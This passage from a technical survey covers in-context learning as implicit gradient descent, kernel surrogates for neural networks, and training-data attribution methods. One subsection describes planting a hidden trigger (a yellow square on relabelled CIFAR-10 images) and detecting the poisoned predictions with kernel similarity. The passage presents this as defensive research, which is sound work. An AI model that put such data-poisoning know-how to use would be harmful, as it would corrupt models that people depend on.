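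Different algorithms can give matching predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. Only the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V affect the output, and multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by the same number changes nothing. After correcting for this scale, the researchers found that the trained products matched the construction. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones had the same loss as both. The trained and constructed layers also failed in the same way on larger inputs, where a learning rate tuned to small inputs makes gradient descent overshoot.

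Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved a theorem that accounts for this. With normally distributed inputs, a single linear attention layer reaches the lowest possible average loss by taking one gradient step. If the d coordinates of the input are independent and have variance 1, the best step size for n examples is n/(n + d + 1). In ten dimensions, that is about 0.48 for ten examples and 0.99 for 1,000. The best step is smaller for a short prompt because fewer examples give less reliable information about the rule.

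The best layer takes smaller steps along coordinates that vary more. With many examples, this correction (the *preconditioner*) approaches the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is the factor by which linear attention differs from least squares. But the slow weights store a single correction suited to the training distribution, whereas least squares computes a new one for each prompt. The theorem doesn't show that training finds the best layer, but Ahn and colleagues cite a separate proof by Zhang and colleagues that gradient descent does.

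The match with gradient descent weakens as the models become more realistic. Linear networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, to even out the curvature of the loss, described them well. When von Oswald and colleagues put back the softmax and the usual normalisation, the trained models still resembled gradient descent, but less closely. When they placed inputs and targets in separate tokens, which is closer to how text arrives, a two-layer network appeared to use its first layer to copy each target next to its input and its second to take the gradient step. They could train this network only with a softmax in the first layer.

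Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained standard transformers, softmax included, on eight-dimensional regression. Their best model, with 16 layers, made almost the same predictions as ordinary least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many linear rules fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the rule with the smallest weights. When the targets were noisy, its predictions matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

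These results don't identify the algorithm in the deeper models, because taking many gradient steps from zero and solving the equations directly both lead to the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore looked for intermediate results with *probes*, small networks trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. In a four-dimensional problem, the probes could read the sum Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ from about layer 7 and the fitted weights from about layer 12. Successful probes show that the information is present, though the model may not use it. Several regression methods also compute both quantities, so finding them doesn't show which method the model uses. The activations encoded both quantities nonlinearly, whereas the theoretical constructions encode them linearly.

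### The claim that prompting is implicit fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the claim to language models trained on text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on examples of a task, and they describe in-context learning as an implicit form of it. Their derivation drops the softmax and separates the examples' contribution to attention from that of the query text:

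M₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (M₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

M₀ is the matrix that attention would apply without any examples, and the examples act as a change to it. This is the dual form of a trained linear layer in reverse, so Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients".

The resemblance to gradient descent does not show that a model is doing gradient descent on the task in the prompt. Any sum of outer products is one gradient step, from zero, on the problem of predicting the values from the keys, and that problem may be unrelated to the task. To do gradient descent on the task, the values would have to contain the task's errors, as they do in von Oswald's construction, and the derivation does not guarantee that.

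The case rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. They compared each model given up to 32 examples in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those examples. Fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in prompt order. On average, prompting corrected 86% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23 respectively for the smaller and larger models, compared with about zero for random changes.

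The overlap in corrections is partly a result of how well prompting worked. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Prompting therefore corrected at least three quarters of the model's mistakes, so it was bound to correct many of the few that fine-tuning did, whatever the mechanism. Dai and colleagues also designed an attention layer by analogy with momentum, and it outperformed the standard one. This supports the analogy as a source of designs, but it is only indirect evidence about how the standard layer works.

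### Two hypotheses and a test of the weights

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis holds that for any weights produced by pretraining on unlabelled data, and for any well-defined task, in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on the model or some part of it. The existence hypothesis holds only that, for a given task, some transformer weights make the two equivalent. They argue that the regression experiments support only the existence hypothesis. The transformers in those experiments were trained only on sequences of inputs and targets, drawn from the same family of problems on which they were later tested, whereas a language model is trained to predict text and its in-context learning emerges during that training.

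Shen and colleagues then asked whether the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, resemble von Oswald's matrices. LLaMA-7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers. If x and y each have that many entries, the key and query matrices each have 8,192 rows and columns, or about 67 million entries. The construction allows only 4,096 of these to be nonzero, so more than 99.99% must be zero. In the value matrix, about 75% must be zero. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so Shen and colleagues counted those below a small threshold. They found LLaMA-7B's matrices much less sparse than the construction requires.

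This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. In the worked example, the key matrix and the query matrix are both [1, 0; 0, 0], so three quarters of their entries are zero. Rotating all keys and queries by 45 degrees turns both matrices into [0.71, 0; 0.71, 0]. Only half the entries are now zero, but the dot products between keys and queries stay the same, and so does the layer's output. Rotating the token vectors too can remove the remaining zeros. A fairer test would measure something that rotation doesn't change, such as the rank of W_KᵀW_Q.

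The projection matrix is another difficulty because it contains the number of examples, N. A model that handles prompts of any length would have to compute N, and the formula divides by zero when there are no examples. A layer that always receives ten examples avoids both problems.

Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from training step 310,000 to 380,000. Its weights kept changing, but its ability to classify news from examples hardly changed. They infer that a family of weights supports in-context learning, and that a proof about one setting of the weights is not enough. That is correct, but the construction also belongs to a large family of equivalent weights, so the observation is not strong evidence against it.

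### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is probably not gradient descent, because the two respond differently to the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order has no effect, whereas a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples in the prompt.

In LLaMA-7B, prompting was much more sensitive than fine-tuning to the order of the examples. The experiment used a news classification task with eight examples in ten different orders, and measured how much the model's output probabilities varied from one order to another under each method. Prompting was more sensitive whether the fine-tuning used full-batch gradient descent, small random batches or Adam. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed a similar difference.

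Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that the conflict disappears if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai's experiments. The construction of Akyürek and colleagues also handles one example at a time. The order of the examples then affects the result. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the delta rule left the memory at (3.8, −1.6), but storing the same pairs in the opposite order would leave it at (5, 0.8). Even von Oswald's batch construction can become sensitive to order when layers are stacked, because each token in a language model attends only to the tokens before it.

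Shen and colleagues included small batches and Adam because they knew of the one-at-a-time construction. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the examples, measured sensitivity to order only every 20 passes, and found that it declined during training. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, after which the last example still has an advantage that later passes would reduce. The order argument therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent, but a single ordered pass remains largely untested.

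### Comparing output distributions

Prompting and fine-tuning can agree on the most likely answer and still give very different probabilities to everything else. Shen and colleagues therefore compared the ten most probable tokens after each, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. They used four classification datasets and one to eight examples. In some runs they fine-tuned all of LLaMA-7B, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, which was their best guess at where an implicit model might be.

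Prompting and fine-tuning gave clearly different distributions in all these variants, while changing the order of the examples in a prompt made much less difference. Fine-tuning also made poorer use of a few examples. On the news dataset, its accuracy was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512, and it needed all 512 to match prompting with a handful. The difference between the methods was about as large in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as in LLaMA-7B.

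In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training. Most pairs also had few top tokens in common, even though gradient descent produced both models. A low overlap with one fine-tuned model therefore does not rule out gradient descent with other settings or on another part of the network, and trying every possible part is computationally infeasible. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis and grant that their universal version of it may be too strong.

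### Untrained models and the order of the layers

Deutch and colleagues compared Dai's similarity scores with those of a transformer with random weights, a baseline the original experiments lacked. An untrained model cannot learn from its prompt, so its score measures how much similarity arises without any learned algorithm.

Deutch and colleagues first corrected the measurements. Dai and colleagues had scaled the attention outputs to equal length before subtracting the output without examples. Deutch and colleagues show that this scaling can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25 if the changes are large enough. Without it, the average similarity for the smaller GPT model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Deutch and colleagues also compared the changes in attention scores, whereas Dai and colleagues had compared the scores themselves. Four of the datasets in the table concern sentiment,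 and CB concerns whether one statement follows from another.

| Dataset | Change in outputs, trained | Change in outputs, untrained | Change in attention, trained | Change in attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

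On the output scores, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets, which gives little support to the idea that language models learn to fine-tune themselves. The attention scores count less against this idea, because the trained model scored much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on SST2 and Subj.

Deutch and colleagues also point to a mismatch in information flow, which they call *layer causality*. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, but in backpropagation a layer's gradient depends on the layers above it. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, for example, the gradient for the lower weight w₁ is w₂x, which contains the upper weight. To imitate its own fine-tuning, a model would need information from layers it has not yet reached. Panigrahi and colleagues have shown that a large transformer can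 in principle simulate the training of a smaller one inside its own layers, but Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models do so.

They tried a form of gradient descent without this mismatch. It predicts the next token directly from each layer's output and uses the resulting loss to update only that layer. The average cosine similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention changes. These values are still low, since a cosine of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees, close to perpendicular. The new method also makes larger updates, and the researchers could not rule out that this caused the improvement.

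The objection from layer causality applies to the claim that a prompt fine-tunes the language model itself, but not to the more modest claim that the activations contain a small linear model, because a single layer can compute that small model's gradient, as in the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4). Deutch and colleagues stress that researchers have used "gradient descent" for both.

### Rewriting a prompt as a change in weights

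A more recent result seems to avoid all these difficulties because it is exact. In a transformer block, a feedforward network follows the attention layer and begins by multiplying the attention output by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output for a query on its own and a′ the output when the prompt comes before it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the prompt has the same effect as adding

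ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to the matrix W. The reason is that aᵀa = ‖a‖², so (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. The change is a single outer product, and it is the smallest change that gives the feedforward network the same input. Real blocks also add the attention output to their final result, which requires a second change, to a constant term. The theorem covers stacks of such blocks. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the original network with the prompt and the altered network without it agreed to within about one millionth.

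For example, let W = [1, 2; 0, 1], and suppose the prompt changes the attention output from a = (1, 1) to a′ = (3, 1). The formula gives ΔW = [1, 1; 0, 0]. The altered matrix [2, 3; 0, 1] maps (1, 1) to (5, 1), the same result as applying the original W to (3, 1). For another query, the same prompt changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The correct result is W(1, 2) = (5, 2), but applying the altered matrix to (1, 0) gives (2, 0). Each query needs its own ΔW, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all queries.

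The identity holds for every prompt and for all weights, including random ones, and it still holds with a recurrent network in place of attention. It therefore cannot explain why a trained model learns from examples and an untrained one does not. Dherin and colleagues also add the prompt's tokens one at a time and write the resulting sequence of weight changes as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form follows from algebra. Any change from W to W + G is a gradient step with learning rate 1 on the loss −Σ GᵢⱼWᵢⱼ, but that loss is defined by the change itself. A learning algorithm needs a loss that someone can state before seeing the steps, and by that standard the identity is a change of notation.

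The identity can still be a useful notation for experiments. In a transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from explicit fine-tuning on the same examples, and that both reduced test error in similar ways. They also fitted one fixed weight change to as many as 100 queries with the same prompt. In a one-layer model, this change reproduced the prompt's effect on new queries more accurately as the number of fitted queries grew. Neither result follows from the identity, so both are real findings, but only about models trained on regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

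### Evidence that would settle the question

The experiments on language models described here used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and mostly compared their outputs or activations with those of fine-tuned copies. A decisive test on a current model would start from a more specific claim about one task, including the loss, the implicit model, the layers that perform the optimization steps, and the order in which those layers use the examples.

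Researchers could then look for the remaining error on each example in the layers' values. In the worked example, the second layer uses errors of −0.5 and −1, while the original targets are 2 and 4. A layer that only retrieves or averages labels would have the labels as its values. If the values instead tracked the remaining errors and shrank from layer to layer, they would be hard to explain without some iterative fitting procedure. To show that the model uses these errors, researchers would have to change its current prediction for one example and check that the example's influence on the final answer changes by the amount the gradient formula gives.

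Changing the labels in a prompt can distinguish gradient descent from other methods, such as kernel smoothing. If the implicit model is linear and starts at zero, raising the target of an example whose input points away from the query lowers the prediction after one gradient step. A kernel smoother averages the targets with positive weights, so the same change raises its prediction. Prompts with few examples can distinguish a single gradient step from exact least squares, because one step generally does not fit even those few examples exactly.

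The examples may instead mainly help the model recognise a task it already learned in training. Dherin and colleagues cite conflicting evidence. Min and colleagues found that replacing the labels with random ones did not dramatically reduce accuracy, while Wei and colleagues found that larger models start to learn from switched labels. Recognition would be much less useful in tasks with an invented rule and meaningless labels.

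An untrained copy of the model should fail these tests, and the trained model should pass them on prompts that the researchers did not use to find the mechanism. If the errors appeared in the predicted layers and the interventions had the predicted effects, the model would be doing gradient descent on that task in much the same sense as von Oswald's trained layer. If the model's answer depended on the labels but not on its current errors, plain error-driven gradient descent would not explain how the model does that task, although the model might still use it for another.

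## Do kernel surrogates explain individual predictions faithfully?

A kernel machine's output is a weighted sum over its training examples, so one can explain a prediction by listing the examples that contributed most. To explain a network this way, researchers either rewrite its layers in kernel form or fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that stands in for the network.

A surrogate can match the network's accuracy without making the same individual predictions. It can also match those predictions without showing how removing part of the training data would change them. People who learn that a prediction rests on certain examples usually assume that the network would have answered differently without them, so the effect of removing data matters a great deal for this kind of explanation.

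### Reading a layer as attention over its training data

Irie and colleagues recorded every input to each linear layer during training. After training, they computed the dot product of each stored input with the layer's input for a test image. By the primal-dual identity, these dot products are the layer's attention weights over the stored inputs. They stored 384,000 inputs per layer for their main network, which had two hidden layers and classified 97% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

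The most attended images were not always good explanations. For a handwritten 6 that the network classified correctly, some images of 0 scored at least as high as the best 6s. Adding up the weights for each class was more informative. The table shows how often the class with the largest total matched the network's output or the true digit.

| Layer | Network right: matches output | Network wrong: matches output | Network wrong: matches true digit |
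|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Middle | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

When the network was wrong, attention pointed to its wrong answer far more often than to the true digit. Simple resemblance between images accounts for much of this agreement, which weakens it as evidence that attention reveals the network's reasons. The first row gives results for the input layer, which receives raw images, so its dot products compare pixels and would be the same in an untrained network. The last layer adds about ten percentage points.

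Attention weights also leave out the error signals, which determine what each stored input contributes. In the earlier example of a layer trained on (1, 0) and (1, 1) with error signals 2 and −1, the query (3, 1) gives the two inputs attention weights of 3 and 4. The second input gets more attention, but it lowers the output by 4 while the first raises it by 6. Irie and colleagues tried multiplying the attention weights by the size of the error signals and found no consistent pattern, presumably because the size leaves out the sign.

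The dual form revealed more about forgetting. The researchers trained a network on MNIST for 3,000 steps, then for another 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, whose clothing images used the same ten outputs. Accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, all the digit examples are still in memory, and leaving out the clothing entries would restore the earlier network exactly. The digits are hard to retrieve because test digits also overlap with the stored clothing images, which is the crosstalk Kohonen described. In one case, the network mistook a 1 for a 3, and the last layer gave the most attention to dresses, which shared an output with the digit 3.

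Irie and colleagues also trained small recurrent language models on *Aesop's Fables* and on two million words of Wikipedia. For the words "Her principal" in an article about a warship, the most attended passages came from other articles about warships and described a ship's "main" guns or "secondary" armament. A passage about the singer Nina Simone with a similar sentence structure was not among them. These examples are suggestive, but the experiment did not test whether the passages affected the prediction.

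The method can't be applied to an already trained model unless the training run can be repeated exactly. Irie and colleagues also estimate that the record for one self-attention layer of the largest GPT-3 model would take 14 petabytes. They note that the method can show which training inputs a layer combines, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful output.

### Fitting a kernel machine to a trained network

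The tangent kernel at the final weights requires no record of training. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to build surrogates for classifiers, including some they had downloaded already trained.

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, each with its own gradient. The full empirical NTK compares every output on one input with every output on another. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that makes a table of 250 billion entries. The *trace kernel* compares only matching outputs and adds up the results:

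k(x, x′) = Σ_c g_c(x) · g_c(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

Here g_c(x) is the gradient of the score for class c, and g(x) is the list of all these gradients. Dividing by the lengths gives identical inputs a similarity of 1 and keeps examples with large gradients from dominating.

The table now has 2.5 billion entries, but computing the trace kernel for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, still took 389 GPU-hours. Engel and colleagues therefore also tried a *random projection*, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it to 10,240 numbers. The projection approximately preserves the dot products and cut the time to a little over an hour.

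Engel and colleagues fitted the surrogate, a kernel machine with a separate set of coefficients for each class, to the original training labels. Each training example's *attribution* is its term in the surrogate's score plus an equal share of the constant, so the attributions add up exactly to the score. They therefore explain the surrogate perfectly, but they explain the network only to the extent that the surrogate behaves like it.

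With the trace kernel, the surrogate imitated the network much less well when it was fitted to the network's own outputs. The researchers suspect that the surrogate and the network match more closely when they solve the same optimisation problem.

### Measuring faithfulness

Earlier studies often judged surrogates by test accuracy. But two classifiers that each get 93% of 10,000 images right can disagree on as many as 1,400 of them, if they make their mistakes on different images. Engel and colleagues therefore used two other measures.

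*Kendall's τ* is a rank correlation. Here it compares two rankings of the test images, one by the probability that the network gives to the correct class and one by the surrogate's probability for that class. τ is the share of image pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.78 means that they agree on 89% of pairs. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation can be misleading here. If two accurate classifiers give outputs close to 0 or 1, it is nearly 1 even when their errors are unrelated. In a simulation of that case, τ was only 0.5.

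The *shared error rate* is the number of test inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number on which at least one is wrong.

The table compares surrogates for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a transformer, on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Accuracy is shown as the difference from the network's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Kernel | ResNet18: accuracy | τ | Shared errors | BERT: accuracy | τ | Shared errors |
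|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel | −0.3 | 0.78 | 0.75 | +0.1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Trace kernel, projected | −0.2 | 0.74 | 0.77 | +0.1 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Trace kernel, not divided by lengths | −0.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Gradient of summed class scores, projected | −0.3 | 0.41 | 0.71 | +0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Last hidden layer's activations | −0.2 | 0.63 | 0.73 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

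All these surrogates come within 0.6 points of the network's accuracy, but τ ranges from 0.41 to 0.81. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how closely a surrogate follows the network.

The trace kernel does well on individual predictions. Its accuracy and shared error rate imply that it assigns a different class from ResNet18 on at most about 200 of the 10,000 test images. Its τ of 0.78 is harder to interpret, because images that are difficult for one network are often difficult for another. Comparing two separately trained copies of ResNet18 would show how much of that correlation is specific to this network.

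A kernel can also score high on one measure and low on the other. On CoLA, the kernel built from the last hidden layer shares the most errors with BERT but has one of the lowest values of τ. It can reproduce most of the network's decisions while ranking predictions by confidence quite differently.

A kernel surrogate can closely match a network on ordinary test images and still differ from it on altered ones. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell 7s from 1s and built SVMs from the networks' tangent kernels. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the images caused errors much more easily in the SVMs than in the networks.

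#### Many small contributions

In the trace kernel attributions that Engel and colleagues plotted, most of each score came from the bulk of the training data, so they warn that showing only the few highest-scoring images can mislead. Bell and colleagues had found similarly broad contributions with the exact path kernel. However, this pattern depends partly on the choice of kernel, so it may be partly a property of the surrogate. Typical attributions were much more tightly clustered when the kernel was not divided by gradient lengths.

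#### Tracing poisoned predictions

Someone who can tamper with training data can plant a hidden trigger in a network. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled them as one target class. The trained network then assigned that class to new images with a yellow square. To detect such images, they found the five training images most similar to each new image under each kernel and flagged the new image if at least three of the five were poisoned.

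With the trace kernel, the method detected every poisoned test image, and 99.99% of its alarms were correct. With the last hidden layer's activations, it missed half the poisoned images, and only 1.65% of its alarms were correct.

The method is a useful filter, but its success does not show that the surrogate is faithful. The trace kernel without the division by lengths also detected poisoned images almost perfectly, although its surrogate had a τ of only 0.13 on those images and shared 1% of the network's errors. The filter works as long as images with yellow squares resemble one another in the kernel, and it doesn't use the surrogate's coefficients or predictions.

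### Predicting the effect of removing data

Retraining a network without each example in turn is far too expensive, so researchers use *influence functions*, a tool from statistics that estimates the result from the trained model:

influence of example i on a query x = ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With this sign convention, the formula estimates how much the output would change if example i were removed. For large networks, researchers usually replace H with GᵀG + λI, where the rows of G are the gradients for the training examples and λ is a small constant.

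Without H⁻¹, the formula is the tangent kernel between the query and the training example, multiplied by the derivative of that example's loss. The inverse corrects for overlap among the training examples, much as C⁻¹ does in the least-squares memory that linear attention approximates.

Suppose f(x) = wx is trained with half the squared error on two examples, both with input 1 and with targets 2 and 4. The best weight is 3, and without the second example it would be 2. H is 2 and the gradient on the second example is 3 − 4 = −1, so the formula predicts a change of −½, to 2.5. The predicted change is too small because the removed example is half the training data. A more exact formula divides the predicted change by 1 minus the example's share of H. That share is ½, so the corrected change is −1, which gives the correct weight of 2. With thousands of examples, this correction is usually negligible.

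The path kernel's shares do not measure the effect of removing an example, and for this model they never converge. After 10 units of gradient flow from w = 0, the two examples have contributed −8.5 and 11.5 to the prediction for input 1. After 100 units, they have contributed −98.5 and 101.5, because they continue to push the weight in opposite directions after it has stopped changing.

#### TRAK

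Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, derive a similar estimate by treating the network as a kernel machine. They replace it with its linear approximation around the final weights θ*:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

A classifier with this output is a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, or equivalently a kernel machine with the empirical NTK. Statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. TRAK shrinks the gradients with a random projection and applies a simplified version of that formula:

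score of example i = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

φ(x) and φᵢ are the projected gradients for the query and the training example, and the rows of Φ are those of all the training examples. The probability that the model gives to example i's correct class is pᵢ. A positive score means that the example supports the model's answer. TRAK averages the components of the score over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then sets small scores to zero.

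Park and colleagues point out that the single-model version also follows from influence functions if one replaces the Hessian with its standard approximation. Both methods therefore rely on the same linearisation.

*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* defines the *linear datamodeling score* to test attributions. The test retrains the model on many random subsets of the data and predicts each new model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. In experiments with image classifiers and BERT, TRAK did about as well as a method that fits its attribution scores to thousands of retrained models, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

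### Removing data from language models

Retraining tests are hard to run on large language models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on more practical tasks. No attribution method was best at every task, and simpler methods sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. The attribution methods became much worse at finding unsafe training examples when the data also contained refusals of harmful requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples.

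In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran retraining tests on GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. All but the last two methods in the table correct for overlap among training examples.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC (gradients at full size) | 0.39 |
| LoRIF (compressed gradients) | 0.34 |
| LoGRA (compressed gradients) | 0.31 |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 0.26 |
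| Dot product of compressed gradients | 0.06 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.01 |

LoGRA and the plain dot product use gradients compressed to the same size, so comparing them shows how much the correction helps. Similarity in the tangent kernel alone barely predicts what will happen when data is removed. Even the best score is a modest correlation. EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer a set of queries that LoRIF answered in under five minutes.

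Li and colleagues also removed 50 examples one at a time from a smaller training set of 1,024, repeating the experiment with 50 random seeds. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was about 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. Retraining on many subsets was infeasible for their models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, so they tested whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples made the model's response more likely. This test measures the effect of adding data instead of removing it.

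*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also reports a retraining test. Removing the 20, 50 or 100 examples chosen by its method increased the loss on generated text more than removing those chosen by three other methods. The test covered only four generated samples, so it is weak evidence about how well the method works in general.

#### Finding the source of a fact

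Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined why attributions fail in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK ranked the right document first 88% of the time when each fact had one document, but only 7% of its top 50 choices were correct when each fact had 50. EK-FAC's scores fell from 70% to 45%.

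The researchers then added documents that copied the wording of the test question but described a different function. TRAK now found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC found 6% on average. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found 96%.

The gradients did contain the necessary information. A document's score normally averages over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact. The cross-entropy loss also hides tokens that the model already predicts well, because

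gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p/(1 − p))

Yu and colleagues switched to the loss on the right, which removes the factor 1 − p, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, EK-FAC and even the plain gradient dot product found at least 99% of the correct documents, despite the misleading ones. On a harder task with invented rules for sorting objects, EK-FAC went from finding 19% of the correct documents to 55%, while BM25 found all of them.

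#### Sources and causes

A document can state a fact without being the reason a model knows it. Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on 1.56 million examples. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 training examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions about these facts correctly. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after each removal.

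| Examples removed | Published score | With the changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 44 |
| Gradient dot product's choices | 7 | 22 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | – |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 9 | – |

With the changed loss, all three gradient methods identified data that the model depended on. (TRAK might have done better in its published form with its usual averaging, since this test used only one model.)

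The factor 1 − p can still give correct scores for single examples. In the earlier case of a model trained on two copies of one example, the remaining error is zero, so each copy correctly has zero influence. But removing both copies would leave the weight at its starting value of zero. Scores that are correct for single examples can therefore miss the influence of a group, which may partly explain why dropping the factor helped so much when thousands of examples were removed.

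Removing every example labelled as stating the 50 facts lowered accuracy on them by only 9 points. TRAK's choices with the changed loss included just 24% of those examples, but removing TRAK's choices lowered accuracy by 40 points. Yu and colleagues found that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model how to answer a whole type of question. Removing TRAK's choices also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types by 12 points, while accuracy on facts of different types changed by at most 4 points. So the attributions had identified some of this more general data as well as data about the particular facts.

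## Finding learned features with kernel eigenvectors

Attribution methods use a network's gradients to find the training data behind a prediction. Gradients may also reveal which properties of its input a network has learned to detect, such as whether the next word should be a verb. Kernel theory suggests looking for these features in the top eigenvectors of the network's tangent kernel, because a network whose tangent kernel stays fixed during training learns the patterns given by those eigenvectors fastest. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) calls this tendency spectral bias. However, the theory is proved only for networks with a fixed kernel, and these keep the features they had before training instead of learning new ones.

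Jennifer Lin tried the idea on trained networks in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025), even though their kernels had changed during training. She computed each network's tangent kernel after training and compared its top eigenvectors with features identified by other methods.

### From a kernel to a candidate feature

The tangent-kernel similarities between N inputs form an N-by-N matrix K. An eigenvector of K is a list ψ of N numbers with Kψ = λψ, so it assigns one number to each input. A feature such as "the next word is a verb" also assigns a number to each input, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the two lists can be compared.

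In the discussion of changing kernels, training changed the kernel K of the network f(x) = a(b · x) from x · x′ to 9x₁x₁′ + 5x₂x₂′, and only the first coordinate mattered for the task. On the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the first coordinate takes the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second (1, −1, 1, −1). Both lists are eigenvectors of K before and after training. Before training, both have eigenvalue 4, so the eigenvalues don't distinguish them. Afterwards the eigenvalues are 36 and 20, and the top eigenvector is the coordinate that the task depends on, as one would hope. The sum Σᵢ ψᵢK(xᵢ, x) extends an eigenvector ψ to new inputs x, and for the top eigenvector it gives 36x₁.

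Influence functions, by contrast, use the inverse Hessian, which shrinks the leading directions. A method that is good at attributing predictions to data will therefore tend to hide the features Lin is looking for.

For a model with many outputs, Lin either studies one output at a time or stacks the kernel values for all pairs of outputs into a single large matrix. Lin also computes kernels for one layer at a time, counting only the gradients of that layer's weights. As in the dual form, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is an outer product ghᵀ, where h is the layer's input and g is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the layer's output. The layer's kernel is therefore

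(g · g′)(h · h′)

The second factor compares the activations that enter the layer. The first compares how the rest of the model responds to what comes out.

#### Eigenvectors without the matrix

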